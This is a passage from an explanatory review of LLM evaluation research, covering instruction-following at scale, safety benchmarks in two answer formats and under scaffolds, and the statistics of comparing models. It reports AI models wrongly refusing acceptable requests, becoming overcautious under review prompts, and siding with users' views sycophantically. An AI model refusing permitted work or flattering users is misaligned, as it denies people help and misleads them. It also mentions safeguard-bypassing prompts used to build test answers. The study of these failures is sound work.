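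Conflicts between instructions also become much more common at this length. In Qwen3, adding a special marker at the start of the response tended to clash with answering in JSON. Purpura and colleagues drew their instructions from a pool of 21. If every combination was equally likely, any given pair would appear in 7% of prompts with six instructions and 90% of prompts with 20. A model's performance can therefore drop sharply at high counts because it handles one pair badly, even if it hasn't reached a general limit on how many instructions it can follow.

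### Where the results still conflict

Differences in the instructions explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, could apply 37 of Kutomanov's word replacements with 95% accuracy, while the much stronger GPT-5.5 couldn't reliably satisfy seven of Vasileva's instructions at once. The number of instructions therefore means little unless we also know what they ask for and whether they constrain the same text. Goldstein and colleagues found the largest gap between strong and weak models when instructions applied to separate sections. In that setup, a model has to find the right instructions for each part of a long document but seldom has to reconcile many of them in one passage.

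IFScale repeats the request if a model refuses or writes an incoherent report, while Vasileva counts a refusal as a failure. A model that often refuses could therefore look fragile in Vasileva's test but robust in IFScale.

These differences don't fully explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's results. In the outlined documents, which could contain dozens of instructions, it was among the steadiest models and lost 0.7 points per step. In Vasileva's short texts, it declined faster than any other model, from 81% with one instruction to 14% with six. The output limit explains part of this decline, but even with a higher limit, its decay factor was 0.88, well below the 0.95 of Llama 3.1 70B, a much older and smaller model.

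## Safety benchmarks in two answer formats and three scaffolds

A safety benchmark measures whether a model's answers are biased, false, harmful or too eager to please. Two studies gave models the same safety questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The older study compared models of different sizes within four families and found a larger gap between the two formats in the smaller models. The newer study tested large models from different developers and found big gaps that didn't correspond to how strong the models were. It also tested *scaffolds*, the programs around a model that split up tasks, call the model several times or give it tools.

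### Four families in 2023

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, wrote open-ended questions about fairness, personal harm, legality, privacy and civic virtue, including a request to insult millennials. They turned each question into multiple choice by adding a safe reply, often a refusal, and an unsafe one, which they obtained with prompts that bypassed a model's safeguards. GPT-4 judged whether the open-ended answers were harmful. The last column of the table below gives each model's score on multiple-choice science questions, which served as a control.

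| Model | Safety, multiple choice | Safety, open-ended | Gap | Science, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM 7B | 57.3% | 92.0% | 34.7 | 78% |
| InternLM 20B | 69.3% | 96.0% | 26.7 | 86% |
| Qwen 7B | 54.7% | 97.3% | 42.7 | 82% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.3% | 98.7% | 29.3 | 86% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 20.0% | 97.3% | 77.3 | 65% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 45.3% | 100% | 54.7 | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.3% | 89.3% | 64.0 | 61% |
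| Vicuna 13B | 58.7% | 96.0% | 37.3 | 77% |
| Vicuna 33B | 57.3% | 85.3% | 28.0 | 79% |

The gap shrinks with each increase in model size, although for the largest Vicuna model it shrinks only because the open-ended score fell. Wang and colleagues conclude that many models had memorized how to respond to unsafe requests without learning what makes a reply safe. When they trained the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM2 on the safe replies, its open-ended score rose from 85% to 100%, but its multiple-choice score rose only from 17% to 29%.

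The scoring rule may also have widened the gap in small models. A model passed a multiple-choice question only if it picked the safe reply in every order of the options. With two options, random guessing would pass 25% of the time, and a model that always chose the first option would never pass. ChatGLM2's original 17% is below what random guessing would score, which suggests that it tended to pick the same position. The prompt also asked for the "better" answer rather than the safer one. When the models first had to judge whether each option was safe, Baichuan2 7B rose from 20% to 47% and Vicuna 7B from 25% to 51%. But the smallest version still trailed the larger ones in all four families.

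General skill at multiple choice explains some of the trend. Vicuna's science score rose by 16 points between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Baichuan2's science score rose by only one point while its multiple-choice safety score more than doubled, so its safety gain came from something more specific to the safety questions.

### Six large models and three scaffolds

Gringras, in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick on four benchmarks:

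- BBQ has 800 questions about passages involving people from different social groups. In some, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the correct choice is to say so.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, combined into one benchmark, supply 125 requests that a model should refuse and 375 that it should answer.
- A sycophancy test has 500 questions of opinion in which the user expresses a view. The safe answer is the one that resists the pressure to agree.

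Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In *ReAct*, it reasoned in up to five rounds and could use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model looked for bias, flattery and errors in the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise once. In *map-reduce*, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each one separately, and combined the answers.

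Six models each answered 2,617 questions in four set-ups, giving 62,808 answers. Gringras analyzed 60,112 of them. Most of the excluded answers were Gemini's 2,000 answers on sycophancy, which came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro by mistake.

Gringras preregistered the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The final study added a sixth model, Mistral Large 2, and used a simpler regression than planned. A configuration error also limited every response to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 for scaffolds. This may have cut off some answers, as in Fan's JSON tests. In the refusal benchmark, 42% of Gemini's logged responses ended with a call of at least 1,000 tokens, compared with 2% of GPT-5.2's.

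An early version of the study also departed from the plan by detecting refusals with keywords. The revised version uses a language model as judge, as planned. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

### The same questions as multiple choice and in the open

For the format experiment, Gringras gave 220 questions to five of the models, leaving out Gemini. Each model answered every question in both formats, once directly and once by combining three attempts at the full question.

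| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Open-ended answers scored higher on all three safety tests, as they did in 2023. On MMLU, the general-knowledge control, multiple choice scored higher. Guessing could account for much of that gap, since models missed 23.8% of the questions in open form, and guessing among four options would get about a quarter of those right, adding about 6 points. Three of the 50 MMLU questions also refer to options that the open version doesn't show. Without those three, the gap for direct answers falls from 8.8 points to 6.0.

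The two formats differ in scoring as well as in wording. A program compared the multiple-choice answers with a key, while another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would produce the same gap as a real change in behavior. On BBQ, for instance, "cannot be determined" is wrong when the passage contains the answer, but a judge looking for bias might accept it. A language model checked 30 open-ended BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but no human rescored them. The questions about AI should show whether the judge is lenient in general, but there are too few of them to tell. The difference between formats on those questions is −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from −16 to +15.

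Even with multiple-choice questions, a change to the scoring program can shift one model's score and barely affect the others. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers, and scoring the last answer in its response instead of an earlier one raised its BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) argues that a multiple-choice score can measure which hazardous facts a model knows without measuring whether the model would refuse to share them in open-ended use.

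The size of the sycophancy gap varied greatly between models:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 | 0.7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 | 0.9 |

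Either GPT-5.2 or Opus looks least sycophantic, depending on the answer format. GPT-5.2 has the smallest gap between formats on sycophancy and Opus has the largest, although both were among their developers' strongest models. The size of a model's gap also depends on the benchmark. On BBQ, GPT-5.2 has the largest gap of the five models, at 9.2 points, while the other four have gaps between 3.3 and 4.2 points.

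### Scaffolds and direct scores

None of the registered hypotheses concerned capability, and the choice of models makes its effect hard to study. All six are large and come from different developers, so the study cannot compare models within a family or large models with small ones. The models can be ordered by their direct safety score, though it measures safety rather than capability. The table uses that order and shows how many percentage points each scaffold changed the score.

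| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The score changes under map-reduce don't follow the order of the direct scores. The two models whose scores didn't fall are at the top and bottom of the table, and the two whose scores fell most are second and fifth. The rank correlation between the direct score and the change is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with six models.

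The order of the models is uncertain. Gemini has no results for sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest scores of the four, so its average covers only the other three. Without sycophancy, Opus's direct score would be about 94%, above Gemini's. Gringras first reported that safety rankings reversed completely between benchmarks, with a reliability of zero. The revised estimate of reliability is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the data can't show whether one average score ranks these models well or not at all.

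Averages over the benchmarks also hide cases where a scaffold lowers one score and raises another. Across all six models, map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 64.2% but raised the score for handling requests correctly by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57% of the acceptable requests when it answered directly and 37% with map-reduce. The multi-agent scaffold changed the overall average by less than a point but lowered BBQ scores by 7.6 points.

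Gringras also compared the direct score with the change under map-reduce for each pair of model and benchmark. Pairs with higher direct scores tended to lose more (a rank correlation of −0.41, p = 0.0495), which is the opposite of what one would expect if weaker models suffered more. But the change is calculated from the direct score, and a high score has more room to fall, so some negative correlation would appear by chance.

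### Answer options lost inside map-reduce

The map-reduce scaffold changes the task as well as the number of calls. The model answering a sub-question gets only that sub-question, without the original options. Only the final call, which combines the results, gets the whole question again. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras traced, half the original prompts contained option labels, but at most 4% of the prompts for any sub-question did.

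To see how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every sub-question, with an instruction to consider them. The table gives the number of correct answers to 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
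| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For Opus, the calculation is (186 − 157) / (189 − 157) ≈ 0.91, so most of its apparent loss of safety disappeared when the sub-questions included the options. The recovery may not come from the options alone, because the added instruction also changed the prompt.

A smaller test on 50 BBQ questions supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with one from LangChain, a software library for building such programs. The LangChain scaffold shows the model the original question at every step. Asking five models to reason step by step without splitting the question didn't reproduce the losses either. Their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

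All five models answered these 200 questions, which makes the comparison fairer. DeepSeek, the weaker model, seems to have suffered more than Opus in points (30.5 compared with 16), but Opus lost slightly more in log-odds (1.5 compared with 1.4) because it started close to the top. Llama 4 had the lowest direct score and lost the least on either measure.

### Sycophancy under map-reduce

Llama 4's small overall gain with map-reduce comes from the sycophancy test. It resisted the user's view 11.0% of the time when it answered directly and 29.8% of the time with map-reduce. Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% on the same questions. Without the sycophancy test, Llama 4 would have lost about 3 points overall.

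Llama 4's score started so low that it had much more room to rise than to fall. A scaffold that made answers less predictable would tend to raise a very low score and could lower a higher one, without changing how well either model resisted pressure. With map-reduce, the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the five models narrowed from 38 points to 16.

Gringras considers another explanation, a "sophistication penalty", in which models that split questions more thoroughly might copy more of the user's opinions into their sub-questions and then be swayed by them. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions in 50% of cases, compared with 26% for Llama 4. Across all five models, final answers sided with the user 75% of the time when the sub-questions contained these details and 60% when they didn't.

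If this is right, the scaffold could lower a stronger model's score more because that model is better at splitting the questions. But the study didn't measure how well the models split the questions, and copying the user's views isn't clearly a sign of splitting them well. DeepSeek copied the user's views most often, in 58% of cases, and its score fell by only 4 points.

### Instructions to look harder for bias

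Another experiment fits rather better with the idea that weaker models suffer more. Gringras had the models review their answers in a chain of four calls, with instructions that ranged from minimal to aggressive. The instructions were to look for bias on BBQ and for misconceptions on TruthfulQA. The table compares the aggressive version with direct answers, using 300 questions from each benchmark.

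| Model | BBQ, direct | Change | TruthfulQA, direct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | −2.3 | 98.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | −4.0 | 92.7% | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | −13.0 | 90.7% | +3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | −4.3 | 69.0% | +18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3% | −12.3 | 79.7% | +12.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% | −22.0 | 83.7% | +6.3 |

On BBQ, the best model lost the least and the worst lost the most. The rank correlation between the direct score and the change is 0.83, but with six models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But GPT-5.2 lost three times as much as Llama 4, despite a slightly higher direct score on BBQ and a much higher one on TruthfulQA. In log-odds, Llama 4 and Opus both lost about 0.5, while Mistral lost 1.4.

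The content of the instructions seems to have caused the losses on BBQ. The minimal chain made the same four calls but changed no model's BBQ score by more than 4 points. Most of the losses came from questions that the passage did answer. On those, the share of "unknown" answers across the six models rose from 9% to 32%, and Mistral's accuracy fell by 44 points. The models had become too cautious rather than more biased, but the benchmark counts both as failures.

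The same kind of review raised every model's TruthfulQA score. The two lowest scorers, Llama 4 and DeepSeek, gained most. They had far more errors to correct than Opus, which was already near 100%. So the weaker models' scores often moved further, but the direction depended on what the reviewer was asked to find.

These results are less reliable than the preregistration suggests. Gringras planned to use new questions for this experiment but reused ones from the main study, and didn't run the registered statistical tests. Opus's steadiness also needs independent confirmation, because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6 itself. Although all the models used the same code, small choices about prompts and scoring could have favoured Opus. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. When Opus is left out of the main study's average, the map-reduce loss is still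 5.6 points, down from 7.3.

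## Why the studies disagree

In Gringras's map-reduce test, DeepSeek lost more than Opus in percentage points but slightly less in log-odds on the same answers. Several other conflicts between the experiments also come more from arithmetic or scoring than from the models.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose that a new prompt format lowers a weak model's accuracy from 60% to 50% and a strong model's from 95% to 92%. The weak model has lost 10 points and the strong one 3. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the order reverses:

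weak model: log(50/50) − log(60/40) = 0 − 0.41 = −0.41

strong model: log(92/8) − log(95/5) = 2.44 − 2.94 = −0.50

The odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so they change a lot when a model that makes few errors makes a few more. The strong model's errors rose by 60%, from 5 to 8 per hundred answers, while the weak model's rose by 25%, from 40 to 50.

The same thing happens with Fan's JSON results. Opus 4.7 solved 128 of 133 AIME problems in free text and 121 with JSON, a loss of 5.3 points. GPT-4o lost 12.2 points on MATH-Hard, falling from 56.2% to 44.0%. In log-odds, the losses are

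Opus 4.7: log(121/12) − log(128/5) ≈ −0.93

GPT-4o: log(44.0/56.0) − log(56.2/43.8) ≈ −0.49

Opus lost less than half as many points as GPT-4o but nearly twice as much in log-odds. The log-odds result is poor evidence that JSON hurts Opus more, because the two models solved different problems and Opus's loss isn't statistically significant (p = 0.092). It also depends on very few errors. If Opus had made 10 errors with JSON instead of 12, its log-odds would have changed by −0.73.

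Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o make a fairer comparison because both were tested on the same 100 MATH-Hard problems. Once Haiku had enough tokens to finish its answers, JSON lowered its score by 4.7 points, or 0.40 in log-odds. GPT-4o's loss was 2.6 times as large in points but only slightly larger in log-odds.

Fan's finding that less capable models generally have a larger JSON penalty holds whether the penalty is measured in log-odds or in points. A regression supports it in log-odds, and a rank correlation supports it in points (0.50, p = 0.047). But the correlation uses 16 model-benchmark pairs from only four models, so the pairs aren't independent.

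### Comparisons that hold in any unit

Psychologists have argued about this problem since at least the 1970s. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and in which recall drops further in one condition than in another. The larger drop may not mean faster forgetting, because the experimenter measures the probability of a correct answer, while the theory concerns the quality of a memory, which nobody can observe directly. Loftus drew four curves that could connect the two. With two of them, forgetting was faster in the condition with the larger drop. With the third it was equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth it was faster in the condition with the smaller drop.

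An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor, such as a prompt's format, depends on another, such as the model. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) call an interaction removable if rescaling the scores, without changing their order, can make it disappear. In their example of a 100-kilometre drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, although both increases are 10 km/h.

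This problem shows up in ceiling and floor effects, where scores have little room left to rise or fall, but it can also arise in the middle of a scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified the 66 significant interactions of this simple kind that one psychology journal published in 2008, and found only four that no change of scale could remove.

When two models are compared on the same two formats, one has lost more than the other, whatever unit measures the loss, if it started with a score at least as high and ended with one at least as low, and the models' scores differed in at least one format. The same is true if its score fell while the other's rose.

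GPT-4o mini passes this test against GPT-4o. With Fan's heavy JSON schema, its accuracy fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, a range that includes GPT-4o's whole fall from 56.2% to 44.0%. But GPT-4o mini was more accurate than GPT-4o in free text, so it is the weaker model only by release tier. That lead is uncertain, because when Fan reran the short prompt for the schema experiment, GPT-4o mini led by only 59.0% to 56.3%, which is within the margins of error.

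Most of the other comparisons fail the test because the stronger model usually scores higher in both formats. This is why converting the scores to log-odds could remove nearly all of the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano for Goldstein and colleagues' short documents.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also describe borderline cases, in which one of the groups shows no effect. Fan's comparison of Sonnet and Haiku is close to such a case, since only Haiku lost much accuracy with JSON. A change of unit is unlikely to remove such a large difference, but the comparison depends on Sonnet having lost almost nothing. A non-significant result can't prove that Sonnet's loss was so small, and Sonnet did much worse when Fan repeated the test.

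### Choosing a unit

The best unit for measuring an effect depends on the decision someone has to make. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulate a company that offers mentoring to stop employees from quitting during a pandemic. Mentoring reduces the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect is larger for on-site workers when measured in percentage points (13.9 compared with 3.4), but larger for remote workers when measured in log-odds (1.46 compared with 0.59).

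If the company wants to keep as many people as possible now, it should mentor the on-site workers. If it expects the high rate of quitting on site to end with the pandemic, the log-odds are a better guide to who will benefit most afterwards.

Someone who gives a model 1,000 questions a day should measure the change in accuracy in percentage points, because a fall from 60% to 50% means 100 more errors a day, and a fall from 95% to 92% means 30. A researcher who uses tests of different difficulty to find out whether larger models are less sensitive in general has more reason to use log-odds. Readers can calculate both measures if a study reports the numbers of right and wrong answers in each format.

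### How high the model scored to begin with

Suppose that a format lowers every model's log-odds by 0.4. The loss in points then depends only on where the model started:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.7% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 72.8% | 7.2 |
| 50% | 40.1% | 9.9 |
| 20% | 14.4% | 5.6 |
| 5% | 3.4% | 1.6 |

If the strong model scores 95% on a test and the weak one 50%, the weak model appears four times as sensitive to prompt changes. On a harder test, where they score 50% and 5%, the strong model appears six times as sensitive. Two research teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same two models just by choosing tests of different difficulty.

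The losses in percentage points peak in the middle of the table even though every model is equally sensitive, so such a peak is not evidence for Fan's headroom hypothesis.

This effect can't explain why Opus 4.7 lost only 0.2 points on the HLE problems, though. Fan calls this a floor effect, but Opus scored 28.8% in free text, and a shift of 0.4 from there would cost 7.5 points. With 500 problems and 81 changed verdicts, the 95% margin of error on the loss is about 3.5 points, so a loss that large would probably have been visible. Perhaps most of the problems were either well within Opus's ability or far beyond it, so that extra formatting work could affect only a few.

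Multiple-choice tests have another floor, set by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4.

Now suppose that a format makes each of two models lose a fifth of the answers it knows:

| | Known before | Known after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
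| Strong model | 90% | 72% | 92.5% | 79.0% | 13.5 | −1.19 |
| Weak model | 10% | 8% | 32.5% | 31.0% | 1.5 | −0.07 |

The strong model seems far more sensitive in both units, although both models lost the same proportion of what they knew. Log-odds don't fix this, because their floor is 0% rather than the 25% expected from guessing. Solving the equation for k gives k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75, which can be used to compare the models instead.

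The correction assumes that a model chooses evenly among the options when it can't work out the answer. But a format can steer the model towards wrong labels, as one layout did in Sclar and colleagues' stereotype task.

### Shares and counts

Dividing by a total can also reverse a comparison. Suppose that two models answer 100 questions in two formats:

| | Right in both | Wrong in both | Flips | Average accuracy | Brittleness share |
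|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 44 | 44 | 12 | 50% | 12% |
| Strong model | 92 | 4 | 4 | 94% | 18% |

Each flipped question has a variance of 0.25 within itself, so the brittleness shares are

weak model: (12 × 0.25/100) / (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.030/0.250 = 12%

strong model: (4 × 0.25/100) / (0.94 × 0.06) = 0.010/0.056 ≈ 18%

The strong model flips a third as often as the weak one, but the prompt accounts for a larger share of the variation in its results, because it answers so many questions correctly that its total variance is small. For a user who wants reliable answers, the number of flips is the more useful measure, since the share depends on the test as much as on the model.

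In the study by Romanou and colleagues, the effect of model size seems to depend on the measure. The brittleness share was about half for most of the open models, large and small. It was still above a quarter for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, although their total variance was lower. But the average loss of accuracy, taken over the worst case in each of the study's four kinds of perturbation, was 11.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 5.7 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Part of the difference between the measures may arise because the brittleness share counts flips in both directions, while gains and losses cancel out in a model's accuracy.

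The number of formats also affects the measured share. Even if a model answered at random, its results under two formats would agree on many questions by luck, and the calculation would count this agreement as question difficulty. With k formats chosen at random, the measured share is on average only about (k − 1)/k of its value with very many formats. Two formats therefore give about half the full value and ten give about 90%, so shares from studies with different numbers of formats aren't comparable.

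Liu and colleagues use a different ratio, which also affects their results. They posed each question in four forms and defined robustness as the number of questions a model answers correctly in all four forms, divided by the number it answers correctly in at least one. The table shows this ratio and the percentages used to calculate it for two model families before any extra training.

| Model | Right in all four forms | Right in some | Right in none | Robustness |
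|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | 12% | 65% | 23% | 16% |
| GLM4 32B | 26% | 64% | 10% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 60% | 33% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 59% | 26% | 21% |

Robustness roughly doubles with size in both families, but the share of questions with inconsistent results hardly changes. The larger models can answer more questions, so some questions move from the "none" column to the "some" column while others move from "some" to "all". Liu and colleagues are right that if a larger model can answer a question at all, it is more likely to keep answering correctly when the form changes. But for a question chosen at random, the result is about as likely to depend on the form as it is with a smaller model.

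Guessing inflates the middle column (questions answered correctly in some forms but not all). A model that doesn't know the answer still has an even chance of getting the true/false version right, and that one correct guess is enough to put the question in this column.

### Differences that come from chance

A spread can appear even when a model isn't sensitive at all. Suppose that a model has exactly the same underlying accuracy in ten formats, and a tester uses a new sample of 100 questions for each format. The standard error of each score is √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 4.9 points at 60% accuracy and 2.2 points at 95%. The best of ten such scores exceeds the worst by about 3.08 standard errors on average, so the expected spreads are

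at 60%: 3.08 × 4.9 ≈ 15 points

at 95%: 3.08 × 2.2 ≈ 7 points

The weaker model appears twice as sensitive purely by chance. With 1,000 questions for each format, the expected spreads fall to about 5 and 2 points.

Using the same questions in every format prevents most of this, because a model that gave the same answers in every format would have a spread of zero. The remaining uncertainty comes from answers that change between right and wrong. If b answers go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right among n questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(b + c)/n. For Opus on AIME, it is √13/133 ≈ 2.7 percentage points, about half the measured loss.

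Asking whether a weak model loses more than a strong one means subtracting one uncertain loss from another. Suppose that each model answers 100 questions in two formats and 16 of its verdicts change. Each loss then has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two losses has a standard error of

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points,

and a 95% margin of about 11 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, the tester would need about 1,000 questions, compared with 500 to detect a 5-point loss in one model. Rohrer and Arslan likewise warn that interactions can require surprisingly large samples when an effect is weaker in one group but not reversed. Many of the experiments used only 100 to 200 questions per benchmark, so a difference of a few points between two models' losses means little on its own.

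Commercial models add another kind of noise, since their answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. GPT-4o mini's score with Fan's short prompt varied by up to about 6 points between batches on the same problems. In a single run, JSON seemed to raise Sonnet's accuracy on MATH-Hard by 5 points, but the average over three runs was a loss of 0.6 points.

### How much sensitivity comes from scoring?

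Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording, in how they requested an answer, and in whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. They first scored the multiple-choice answers by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the options. Then they let the models write their answers and used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each one matched the correct answer.

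On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5, so the correct figure is probably 1.7.)

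The lowest score under the first method was 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the scoring failed with some templates, perhaps because the scorer looked for labels that the prompt hadn't used.

Program-based scoring doesn't always make results unstable. On the MATH problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognizes equivalent formulas, and the results were about as stable as with the judge. The judge also helped more on some multiple-choice tests than on others. The researchers ranked the four open models under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order every time. On ARC-Challenge, the judge raised the average agreement from 0.30 to 0.92. On the much harder GPQA Diamond, agreement rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the choice of template still often changed the models' order.

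A model's average score can also stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice test, under all 12 templates. They gave the same verdict under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. On nearly half of the GPQA questions, then, Gemma 2 switched between right and wrong answers at least once, and a better scoring method can't remove those changes. Hua and colleagues nevertheless present these results as evidence that prompts have little effect.

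These results don't show whether weaker models suffer more, because the study includes no model family at several sizes. But they do show that the choice of scale can change which model looks more sensitive. With the judge, the standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was 1.0 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which averaged 83%, and 0.5 points for GPT-4.1 mini, which averaged 96%. In log-odds, the standard deviations are roughly 0.07 and 0.15, which makes GPT-4.1 mini the more sensitive model.

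Measured sensitivity also depends on which model judges the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most sensitive of the seven models when it judged its own answers, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. When GPT-4o mini judged them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, among the lowest.

Romanou and colleagues found much more sensitivity than Hua and colleagues did, but the two studies mostly tested different changes. Romanou and colleagues also found that paraphrase did little harm, lowering scores by at most 1.2 points on average in the six open models they tested and 0.4 in Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-5 lost 5.7. The larger losses came from changes that Hua and colleagues didn't test, such as typos and split or merged words, which lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. The models only had to answer with a letter, so a rigid scoring program would miss fewer correct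 answers.

The effect of model size on these losses also depends on the type of change. In the Qwen3 family, word-level changes lowered scores by 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters, 8.5 at 8 billion and 7.5 at 32 billion. Padding the prompt lowered them by 7.2, 16.5 and 5.4 points, so the largest drop was at 8 billion.

Rigid matching doesn't explain Liu and colleagues' results either. Three language models judged the fill-in-the-blank and open answers by majority vote, and the scoring as a whole agreed with human annotators on about 95% of 200 sampled responses. But Liu and colleagues' four question forms differ from one another much more than Hua and colleagues' templates do, and an open question can be harder than a multiple-choice one about the same fact.

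Scoring more plausibly explains why Seleznyov and colleagues found larger models steadier only under the lenient rule. If the larger models often gave correct answers in different words, their written answers might also look steadier to a judge. But better scoring may remove only part of an effect. In Lee and colleagues' math results, most of the format penalty remained when a language model compared the answers.

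The table below lists the main disagreements and how far units, score height, shares, noise and scoring can account for them.

| Disagreement | What explains it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Llama 2 models are steadier when the greeting or wording changes, but the largest is the least steady across output formats | The smallest version scores about as well as guessing, so a bad output format can't lower its score much | Why the 13-billion-parameter version varied so little across output formats |
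| Larger models are steadier when the tester picks the most probable answer, but not when the models write it | Possibly exact matching that misses correct answers | Whether the trend would change with a judge |
| Brittleness shares are similar at all sizes, but the larger Llama 3.1 loses half as much accuracy | The share counts flips in both directions, and accuracy shows only the net change | Why padding hurts the middle-sized Qwen3 model most |
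| Hua and colleagues find little sensitivity and Romanou and colleagues find much more | They tested different changes, and both found that most models handle paraphrase well | Why typos still cost strong models several points |
| Weaker models decline faster with more instructions in Goldstein and colleagues' tests, but not in Vasileva's | Percentage points exaggerate part of the gap in the first study | Why DeepSeek V4 Pro is among the steadiest models in one study and the least steady in the other |
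| JSON and similar formats lower the accuracy of open models but slightly raise that of newer commercial ones | Not units, since the changes go in opposite directions; noise could account for the small gains | Whether training or capability protects the commercial models |
| GPT-4o mini loses more with JSON than GPT-4o, despite scoring higher in free text | Not units, since its fall includes the whole of GPT-4o's | Which of the two counts as weaker |
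| With image questions, the effect of layout shrinks with size in Qwen2.5-VL and grows in Gemma 3 | Noise may explain part of it | Whether the families really differ, and why |

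## Testing safety across a model family

An evaluator who can't test every model in a family may treat one model's results as evidence about another. This works only if changing the prompt affects both models about equally. Applying a standard correction to small models' results wouldn't make up for unequal effects, because the prompt's layout affects the smaller model more in some families and the larger one more in others.

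### Three inferences from one model to another

Suppose that two models from one family answer the same harmful requests in two formats, with these shares of unsafe answers:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 6% | 14% |
| Large model | 10% | 11% |

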